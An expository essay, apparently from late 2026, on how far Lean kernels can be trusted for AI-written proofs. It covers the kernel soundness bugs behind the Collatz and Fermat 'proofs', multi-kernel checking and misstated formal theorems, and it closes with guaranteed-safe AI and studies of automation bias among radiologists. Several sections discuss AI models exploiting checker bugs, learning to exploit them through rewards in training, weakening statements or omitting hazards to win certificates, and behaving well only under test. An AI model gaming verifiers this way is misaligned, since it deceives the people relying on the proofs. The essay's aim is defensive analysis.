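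Comparator still relies on the sandbox, the kernel, its own code and the user's statement of the theorem. According to Lean's documentation, the user must also not compile the model's file before running comparator, because compiling it could change the trusted file. In December 2025, Rute (2025) wrote on the Lean forum that this precaution guarded against hacking that was beyond the abilities of current AI and almost all Lean users. An earlier version of the manual described comparator as necessary only in high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes.

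### Two kernel bugs in July

Lean 4.32.1, released on July 22, fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes (Lean Language Reference, 2026), hostile code could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only if the code ran in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had cruder ways to do this. The bug didn't affect Comparator, which runs the kernel in a separate process from the code.

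The next bug did. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians had tried to settle the conjecture for nearly a century.

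The official kernel accepted the disproof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced this to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel skipped a check on one part of a type definition. Nanoda made that check but had a gap in a different one. In the disproof, the part that the official kernel didn't check contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

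Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so the current version of nanoda rejected the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. Either way, someone using an AI model had produced a single false proof that exploited flaws in two separately written checkers.

The disproof was not a case of an AI model deceiving its user. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* (2026) describes it as a tongue-in-cheek stunt to launch Kumar's company, which uses a different, verified checker. It also reports that anyone who reviewed the proof, including the AI model Claude, could tell that it was cheating. The incident shows that such proofs are possible, but not that models produce them on their own initiative.

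### Why the elaborator can't protect the kernel

Lean's elaborator would have caught the bad term in the Collatz proof, but the proof bypassed it by using Lean's programming features to send a definition directly to the kernel. Some people therefore suggested restricting those features.

De Moura rejected this because the elaborator is untrusted, so soundness can't depend on it to prevent bad terms. An attacker can bypass the elaborator by writing a compiled proof file directly or changing the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject every bad term itself, in its own process.

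McConnell and colleagues wrote this same requirement as "for all *w*". If the kernel is sound only for terms that the elaborator would produce, the elaborator is part of the trusted base. Lean's elaborator is large and users can extend it, so trusting it would defeat the purpose of having a small kernel. The elaborator's checks are still useful for investigating a suspicious proof.

### The August bug hunt

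After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used AI systems to look for more flaws in the kernel. The first round led to six fixes, and nanoda caught all the mistakes. *Lean 4.33.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), the release notes of August 10, lists 12 kernel changes, including the July fixes. Two of the bugs, one of them the Collatz bug, could get a false proof past comparator if it used only the official kernel. The others either couldn't do so or weren't known to affect soundness, and some of the changes only added checks.

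*Lean 4.33.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes three more ways to prove False, found in a second round. The following table covers the July bugs and the most serious ones from August.

| Release with the fix | Flaw | Protection that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | The kernel accepted a malformed definition from code in its own process | Comparator |
| July 28 | The kernel skipped a check on part of a type definition | Nanoda, but not a week-old version |
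| August 10 | The kernel failed to recognize some types of propositions | Nanoda |
| August 21 | The result of a comparison depended on which comparisons came before it | Nanoda |
| August 21 | The kernel treated a malformed term as an ordinary one | Probably the checker lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| August 21 | A counter overflowed and corrupted memory | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime |

The malformed-term bug is the most worrying for anyone relying on a second checker, because it led both the official kernel and nanoda to accept the same false proof even though different people wrote the two kernels. The Collatz proof needed a different flaw in each kernel.

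The memory bug was in the runtime, the software that manages memory for Lean programs, not in the kernel's logic. Triggering it required a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Older versions of the library Lean uses for arithmetic on large numbers also had bugs that could produce wrong results in rare cases. The trusted base therefore includes much more than the kernel's code, and an attacker can search all of it for bugs.

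One of the August changes made the kernel reject numbers larger than 128 megabytes unless the user raises the limit. Without a limit, a short proof can make the kernel calculate an enormous number. For example, 2^(2^40) takes a few characters to write, but its value fills about 137 gigabytes. *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) acknowledges that some legitimate proofs need numbers above the limit, so the default sacrifices a little completeness to restrict the computing resources a hostile proof can use.

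### A very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September the security company Trail of Bits published a few lines of Lean that seemed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and the editor showed its usual check marks. The company found the flaw that made this possible while using GPT-5.6 to test a method of reviewing code (Trail of Bits, *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026).

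The flaw was in a function that extracts part of a text, and the kernel was working correctly. Lean has a logical definition of this function, which proofs normally use, and a compiled version that runs faster. For one extreme input, the two gave different answers. Using both in one proof produced a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

A proof can use compiled code only by assuming the compiler's answer is right, and this assumption appears in the proof's list of axioms. Anyone who read the list would have seen an entry beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The manual also notes that comparator can't check proofs of this kind, because it has no access to the compiler. A user who followed the advice for malicious proofs would not have accepted this one.

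Honest AI-written proofs sometimes use compiled code too. *ProofGate* rechecked 635 proofs by two AI systems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B. All of them passed when the checker trusted the compiler. When it didn't, all 438 DeepSeek proofs still passed, but 11 of the 197 Kimina proofs failed. A user who doesn't trust the compiler would have to reject those 11 proofs, which may well be correct, or ask for new ones.

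### Verified kernels

People were already working on better checkers before the summer's bugs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a checker written in Lean itself, so that people could use Lean to prove facts about it. The checker took 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Its code for handling type definitions was a port of the official kernel's, so it had the Collatz bug too. Carneiro's proof of correctness didn't yet cover that code, but de Moura expected that completing the proof would have exposed the bug.

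In October, Lean began to ship with four kernels besides the official one (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). De Moura introduced the release by citing the Collatz postmortem and the August 24 postmortem on the bug hunt as evidence that AI agents are very effective at finding flaws. A single command now exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox with the official kernel, and a stricter setting runs all five kernels.

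One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of False if set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, and executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

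As with the neural-network verifier vibecheck, an untrusted model wrote part of the trusted base, but con-leche's users can rely on a consistency proof as well as test results. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so a hostile model could in principle have exploited a bug in the official kernel to certify a faulty new kernel. Breitner's supervision and rechecking the proof with nanoda both make this less likely.

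The consistency proof doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would have to affect both versions in the same way to let a false proof pass.

When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians checked it with con-leche, a verified kernel (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

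For a user with an unreviewed AI-written proof, the safest procedure is to write the theorem in a separate trusted file, run comparator before compiling the model's code any other way, and require acceptance by several up-to-date kernels. Requiring several kernels to accept can reject more valid proofs. If five kernels each wrongly rejected 1% of valid proofs, independently of the others, together they would reject almost 5%. But the user can investigate when kernels disagree, and would have no warning of a false proof that all of them accept. Adding kernels doesn't help if the theorem is misstated. Karazoupis (2026) got a misleading statement past all six of comparator's kernel checks in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

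### How often models cheat

The summer's bug reports show that the kernel could fail, but not how often AI-written proofs exploit such failures. The number of bugs people find depends on how hard they look and how good their tools are. Breitner notes that Lean had very few known soundness bugs for years, until AI models became good at finding them. Most of the bugs had probably been there for some time.

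The *ProofGate* audit at least reports how many proofs it checked. None of the 635 contained an unproved gap or an extra axiom, apart from the assumptions about the compiler. If they were a random sample of some larger set of proofs, this would be good evidence that fewer than about 0.5% of that set use such tricks. But the audit relied on the kernel, so a proof that exploited a kernel bug would also have passed. It also provides little evidence about newer models or about problems too hard for them to solve with a valid proof.

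Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly told to. This is encouraging, but a successful exploit would look like a valid proof and could have gone unnoticed. Rechecking the AI-written proofs of early 2026 with the new kernels could reveal such exploits. Any proof that the old kernel accepted and the new ones reject would deserve a closer look.

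Cheating seems most likely during training. If a company rewards a model for every proof that Lean accepts, the model also gets a reward each time it exploits a soundness bug. Suppose one attempt in a million exploits such a bug by accident. Someone who checks 100 proofs will almost certainly not see this happen, but a training run with 100 million attempts would reward it about 100 times, and the model could then learn to exploit the bug regularly.

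Two specialists have bet $256 on whether AI will produce a convincing false proof. In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, published in September, Max bets that within a year an AI-generated proof will pass comparator and still take experienced Lean users at least 48 hours to expose. Thomas, who writes programs that extend Lean, bets against it. The bet also covers proofs of subtly misstated theorems.

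Max argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all its Lean bugs on purpose or came across some when models cheated in training. Thomas expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks people would spot the result quickly. A hostile proof has to pass through comparator's export file, which can't run code, and specialists can then examine the file with many tools. A malformed term that the kernel wrongly accepts often causes errors elsewhere. In the Collatz case, writing out the bad definition as ordinary source code produced an error.

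Thomas's argument is convincing for a short proof of a famous conjecture, because many suspicious experts would scrutinize it. The argument is weaker for a 100-million-line proof, which Thomas also worries about, and weaker still for the thousands of routine proofs that no specialist will examine.

### How independent the checkers are

Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the rival system Isabelle, doubted that a second checker was worth having. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a kernel. Isabelle lets only a small set of trusted functions create a theorem, so it doesn't need to store a proof term for another program to check. Paulson also argued that systems with stored proofs tend to put too much into the kernel. The Collatz bug supports this second criticism,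 because it was in the kernel's built-in handling of complicated type definitions.

August's results weaken the first criticism. Nanoda rejected most of the false proofs from the bug hunt, so a user who had run both checkers would have been safe from those. But these proofs were deliberate tests, not errors that nanoda caught in ordinary use.

Using several checkers gives much less protection if their errors are related. Suppose that in a given month an attacker has a 20% chance of finding a usable flaw in the official kernel and a 20% chance of finding one in nanoda. If these chances are independent, the attacker has a 4% chance of finding flaws in both checkers. If 10 percentage points of each checker's risk come from a flaw they share, and the rest is independent, that chance rises to about 11%.

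Using several kernels protects less against a deliberate search than against accidents, even if their errors are independent. An accidental error in one kernel is unlikely to coincide with a gap in another, but an attacker can download all the kernels, try millions of candidate proofs in private, and submit only one that every kernel accepts. The Collatz proof shows that two flaws can be combined in this way. Each additional kernel makes the search harder, especially if it uses a different method or has a proof of consistency, but a port of an existing kernel adds little.

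By December, Breitner had counted 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests. It has offered 140 valid and 97 invalid proofs for download. Lean's developers add new exploits to the collection, so a later checker is unlikely to repeat a known mistake. Passing the tests doesn't show that a checker has no new mistakes.

### How much fast repairs help

The Lean team repaired the reported bugs quickly. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on July 28. The developers fixed the bug within an hour and published a new release (*Lean 4.32.2*, Lean Language Reference, 2026) the same day. For the text function bug that Trail of Bits reported, a developer proposed a fix for the memory problem after about 90 minutes, and the remaining mismatch took five days to fix.

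These times are measured from when someone reports a bug, and a hostile model wouldn't report one. The flaw in the text function affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. An attacker who had found it earlier could have kept using it against anyone who didn't read the list of axioms.

Because a Lean proof remains available after it is checked, anyone can rerun it once a soundness bug in the kernel is repaired, and a false theorem that passed earlier can then fail. For published mathematics, this limits the lasting damage from such a bug. It helps less if someone has already installed software relying on a false proof, or if a model has already been trained with a reward for writing it.

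## Field evidence on what a checked statement means and what checking costs

Lean's kernel can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what readers think it means. Comparator deals with this by having the user write the statement in a trusted file. But in much of the AI-written mathematics of 2026, a model wrote the statement and its definitions as well as the proof.

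### True statements of the wrong theorem

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog, gives an example of how a short statement can go wrong. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3: *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* ≠ *c*^*n*

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A sound kernel will therefore reject every attempted proof.

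A sound kernel won't catch a mistake that leaves the statement true but weaker. Suppose the model adds the condition that *a*, *b* and *c* are all odd. The left side is then even and the right side odd, so the proof takes one line. A careless translator may make either kind of mistake, but a model optimizing for an easy proof will weaken the statement.

About 290 of the results that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them (13%) doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code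 could easily think Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

### Definitions written by a model

A Lean expert can read the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem and find the error in a minute, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Mathlib, whose definitions human experts check carefully, doesn't yet cover many areas of mathematics. Min, He and colleagues (2026) point out that in such areas, most of the work of formalization is building the missing definitions and the theory around them. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

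The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, states that each one either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom has produced a machine-checked proof of this theorem. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. At 30 seconds per line, a specialist would need about 47 hours to read them. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

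Buzzard considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This argument works well against accidental errors. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group, the real one would be missing from the theorem's list. The theorem would then be false, and a sound kernel would not accept a proof of it.

The argument is weaker if the model chooses definitions to make the theorem easier to prove. If one entry on the list were loose enough to fit any group, every simple group would be on the list and the proof would be trivial. Defining "simple group" too strictly would also make the proof easier, because there would be fewer groups to classify. An auditor with limited time should therefore look first for definitions that make the list too broad or the class of simple groups too small.

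### Auditing a translation

One way to test a statement is to have two people or models formalize it independently and then ask for proofs that each version implies the other. *LeanSide* (2026) lists this among the existing measures of faithfulness, along with similarity of meaning, matching structure, and whether a system silently repairs an invalid step. For example, a misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows 0 implies the correct version, which excludes 0, because it covers more cases. The correct version can't imply the misstated one, because a true statement can't imply a false one, and the missing proof would alert the user. The kernel checks both implications, so this test doesn't require trusting either translator. But it doesn't help if both translators misread the original in the same way.

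Another approach is to have a second model compare the formal text with the original. In *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026), a language model checks each Lean statement against the source passage and returns it for redrafting until it passes. The system locks the statements before the search for proofs begins, so the model looking for a proof can't weaken a theorem that turns out to be hard. Locking is useful whoever does the review, but it preserves any mistakes that the reviewer misses. *MathAdv* (2026), a set of advanced problems in Lean, added a final review by human experts because its developers concluded that models couldn't yet ensure faithful statements by themselves.

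The Atlas library shows how badly review by models can fail. Rammal, Patel and colleagues at Meta built it in the spring of 2026 by having AI agents translate 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. They concluded that formalizing the core of graduate mathematics at scale was now technically and economically feasible. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes several specialists who disagreed. For one book, the project reported formalizing 56% of the target statements, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find any without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry statements proved in Atlas were exactly those already in Mathlib.

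The agents had checked for faithfulness, but other AI models did most of this checking. The criticisms come from a forum discussion and concern particular books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole library. But they show that 45,000 declarations can pass the kernel even though many of them don't mean what the textbook says.

### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

Even if the formal theorem is correct, the Lean proof may not follow the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The chatbot instead used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof, so Lean's check confirms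 the theorem but not the original argument.

They found similar differences in a much larger case. In September 2026 OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof showing that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper concerns an equation whose solution depends on a given function *F*. To control the first *m* derivatives of the solution, the paper requires *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the closest Lean theorem requires *m* + 5.

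The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. Both split *F* into waves of different frequencies *k*. Solving the equation can multiply a wave by roughly its frequency, which uses up one derivative. In the paper, the remaining three derivatives limit each wave's contribution to about 1/(1 + |*k*|)³, small enough that the sum over all frequencies is finite. The Lean proof uses a cruder estimate with a fourth power, so it needs another derivative. The proofs differ more in a later bound on the effect of pressure, where the Lean proof reaches a different inequality by a different method.

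Neither difference affects the theorem, since the Lean proof uses its own versions of the lemmas. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows the theorem is correct. They argue that the Lean proof doesn't verify the paper's versions of the lemmas, though they don't claim those are wrong. This matters to a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in other work, because Lean has checked only the five-derivative one.

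Villatoro (2026), in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, replied that the differences are unsurprising and that people should validate the Lean code, not the paper. Villatoro had read the paper twice and found it convincing but incomplete in places. Validating the code is a good approach for anyone who wants to know whether the theorem is true. But Villatoro also says that a team of mathematicians must examine all 423,500 lines, because a conceptual error in any line would destroy the proof. That is far more than necessary. People need to read only the final theorem and the definitions it depends on, because the kernel has already checked that each step follows. A lemma elsewhere in the code is still true even if its name is misleading or its statement is odd.

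The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a different objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems verified in Lean, but writes that this is basically an appeal to authority. He thinks mathematicians know a result only once they have studied it and convinced themselves. A Lean certificate can't provide that understanding, but people who are only relying on the theorem don't need it.

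A formal statement can also match the official question and still miss what people wanted to know. OpenAI's proof answers a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which an external force acts on the fluid. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". Comparing the Lean code with the official wording would not have revealed this.

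### Definitions of things that don't exist

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is impossible in general. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. No such number exists, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. But a common Lean function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. If a model uses this function in its translation, *n* becomes 0, and Lean will then prove simple facts about 1/(*n* + 1) as if the textbook's *n* existed.

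With more complicated equations, it can be extremely hard to tell whether the number exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always tell for equations with nine or more unknowns, even with a device that determines whether any given program eventually stops. They conclude that how to design AI systems that translate faithfully is a major open problem, and that the usual method of guessing translations until Lean accepts one is bound to produce mistranslations.

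The theorem rules out only a translator that must always either translate a definition correctly or recognize that it can't be translated. A verifier can instead require a proof that the number exists, and reject the definition if the model doesn't supply one. Mathlib's function for finding the smallest number with a given property already requires such a proof. This rule would make the verifier less complete, since it would reject some legitimate definitions whose proofs nobody can find, but it would never accept a definition of this kind that refers to nothing.

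### How much there is to check

A model that writes a proof also determines the proof's length. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran out of memory trying to compile it. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the proof has over 13.4 million lines and took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, but it passed comparator.

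Compiling is much slower than checking because it runs all the tactics, while the kernel checks only the finished proof terms. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in 100 seconds, or about 25,000 lines per second. The table below applies that rate to the other sizes de Moura gives.

| Library or proof | Lines of Lean | Checking time at Mathlib's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.5 million | 100 seconds (measured) |
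| Tau Ceti | Over 3 million | 2 minutes |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Over 13 million | 9 minutes |
| General Courtade–Kumar theorem | Over 50 million | 33 minutes |
| Proposed libraries | Over 1 billion | 11 hours |

The estimates are probably too low. The Fermat proof is about five times as long as Mathlib but took nearly 20 times as long to compile, so its lines may also be harder to check. If checking time grew by the same factor as compiling time, checking would take about 33 minutes instead of 9. Memory is a more serious obstacle. De Moura says the current way of passing proofs to separate kernels doesn't scale to developments of this size, and that Lean needs a more compact file format and a way to recheck only what has changed.

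Even so, checking the Lean proof by computer takes little time compared with human refereeing. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was about 129 pages long and took months to verify, and the version he submitted in 1993 contained an error (Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*). At 30 seconds per line, one person would need more than 50 working years to read the Lean proof, but only a minute or two to read the theorem's statement.

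### Limits that would bound the cost

The simplest protection is a limit on proof length. If a verifier accepts at most a million lines, a model can't make it read a billion. That limit would admit the 500,000-line proof of the Kepler conjecture, but it would also exclude Anthropic's valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Running a trusted fallback alongside the check doesn't help here, because no trusted procedure can prove these theorems without the model.

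A limit on length doesn't limit checking time, because a few characters can make Lean's kernel compute an enormous number. So the designer needs a separate limit on time and memory, or a proof format in which every step takes a small, predictable amount of work. Some of the proofs that Philipp's checkers read are close to such a format.

Dividing a proof into small parts makes such limits easier to apply. Ullrich (2026) counted 60,475 files in the Fermat proof, with a median length of 63 lines, compared with 186 in Mathlib. The system that produced the Fermat proof gave each interesting theorem its own file and separated statements from proofs. Once the kernel has checked the definitions and statements, it can check the proofs in any order, and a change to one proof doesn't require rechecking the others. If each file may use at most 10 seconds on one core, 96 cores can check all 60,475 in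 at most about an hour and three-quarters. The designer also has to limit the number of files, because a model could otherwise keep adding more.

The most useful limit may be on how much people have to read. A user could require that the statement use only Mathlib's definitions, plus at most 200 new lines. At 30 seconds per line, the audit would take under two hours, however long the proof is. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem easily meets this limit. Experts would have to add the missing definitions to Mathlib before the Hodge conjecture and the classification of finite simple groups could meet it.

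### From mathematics to software

Proofs about software have the same problem with specifications. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that, for any input under one gigabyte and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original.

This guarantee is valuable, but a program whose compression and decompression functions both returned their input unchanged would also meet it. The theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller or readable by other programs, so a user who wanted proof of those properties would have to add them to the specification. The AI's version is very unlikely to be such a program, because it also passed the library's test suite.

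### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs that AI systems will behave safely in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of methods, each with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in that world model. The certificate can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

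Suppose a warehouse robot must be able to stop within half a meter. If it moves at speed *v* on a floor with friction *μ*, its stopping distance is about *v*²/(2 × 9.8 × *μ*) meters. In the world model, friction is always at least 0.5, so a robot moving at 2 meters per second stops within 0.41 meters and the verifier issues a certificate. On a wet floor with friction 0.2, the same robot travels 1.02 meters and may hit someone. The proof is still correct, but it only covers floors with friction of at least 0.5. The collision-avoidance software that Cook examined had the same weakness.

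Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model cover every effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. If the model allows for friction as low as 0.2, the proof fails until the robot slows to 1.4 meters per second, which makes it safe on wet floors but 30% slower on dry ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues base their case for this approach largely on the limits of testing. Testers can miss dangerous behavior, and a developer can hide a backdoor that is practically impossible to find without knowing its trigger. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day. An AI system might also recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the situation with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the failure rate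 fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory better.

People also have to test the world model, so the approach doesn't escape the limits of testing. But a floor doesn't behave differently when someone measures its friction, while a deceptive AI might behave differently when someone tests it. This advantage is smaller when the world model has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues note that drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. A complete world model for an AI system that advises millions of people would have to predict how those people respond, and nobody knows how to write one.

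Specifications are also difficult to write. "Never cause harm" requires formal definitions of harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to define in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, or defining harm separately for each setting.

The danger is greatest if an untrusted model writes the world model, because leaving out a hazard makes safety easier to prove. A model that omits wet floors, by accident or on purpose, gets its certificate sooner. The existence of a proof is therefore no evidence that the world model is right, whereas in the classification of finite simple groups it was evidence that most of the definitions were right. Human experts or independent measurements have to confirm the world model before anyone relies on the certificate.

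By the end of 2026, AI had made proofs far easier to produce, but much less had changed for specifications and world models. The newsletter *July October 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* (2025) had warned that funding for formal methods, especially Lean, would not improve AI security by default, and urged researchers to apply the new tools to real security problems. One project that does this is Signal Shot, which the messaging service Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO announced in April 2026. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026), given two days later, describes the project's goal as verifying the protocol that protects the messages of more than 100 million people, along with the code that implements it. This is easier than verifying an AI system's effects on the world, because the protocol and the code already have precise definitions. The specification still has to define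 what an attacker can do, and a proof about intercepted messages wouldn't cover someone who picks up an unlocked phone.

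## Studies of reviewers who see the model's suggestion

A kernel can't determine whether a specification is right or whether a world model leaves out a hazard, so people have to judge these things. People also read scans, review code and grade chatbots' answers, though AI models now do much of this work too. A person or model that has seen a suggestion may need less evidence to agree with it than to reject it. If so, the rule for accepting an answer depends on the suggestion, which breaks the condition that keeps suggestions from affecting the verdict. In people, this is called automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it.

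### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each scan. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

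| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. Every scan came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without one. Help from correct suggestions may explain part of the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of such research, also warns against applying the figures directly to clinical practice, because the AI was simulated.

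In a newer experiment with a real AI product, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK's breast screening program examined 60 mammograms alone, and again with the AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included many scans on which the AI was wrong. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that the readers also fixed their gaze on these scans slightly less often when they had the AI.

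False alarms had no such effect. On the 14 cancer-free scans that the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers gave the right answer more often with the AI (39%) than without it (21%), though they may just have become less willing to call women back in the second round. It therefore seems that a hostile model would mislead readers more effectively by leaving a cancer unmarked than by marking healthy tissue. Extra marks can still waste readers' time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives median reading times of 25 seconds for scans with no marks and 34 seconds for scans with four or more.

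False alarms can mislead beginners. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, gave nine radiologists 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false AI finding. The three least experienced readers rated the falsely marked spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. The AI also cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds and raised the share of aneurysms the beginners found from 69% to 100%.

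Training made a similar difference among 20 radiology residents who read written descriptions of invented breast cases. When the AI's estimate of the cancer risk was deliberately wrong, early-stage residents chose the right treatment plan in 45.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% when it was right. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, at 89.3% when the estimate was wrong and 90.7% when it was right (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 2026).

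Experts can also catch a model's errors in realistic work. In a trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant fabrications, and the cardiologists using it usually noticed them. Many of these errors were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. A hostile model would make errors that are harder to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort.

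### AI triage in breast screening

In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 to determine how many radiologists would read it. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two, the standard number, read each scan scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

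Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and that they detected 29% more cancers. If workload means the number of readings, radiologists read each woman's scan about 1.1 times on average instead of twice.

The main question was whether more cancers would appear between screenings, which would suggest that the radiologists had missed them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women.

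| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AusDoc's headline says that AI cut cancers between screenings by 12%, but the 95% interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial shows that the rate was not more than 20% higher, the limit its designers had set in advance. It can't separate the benefit of the triage from that of the marks on the scans.

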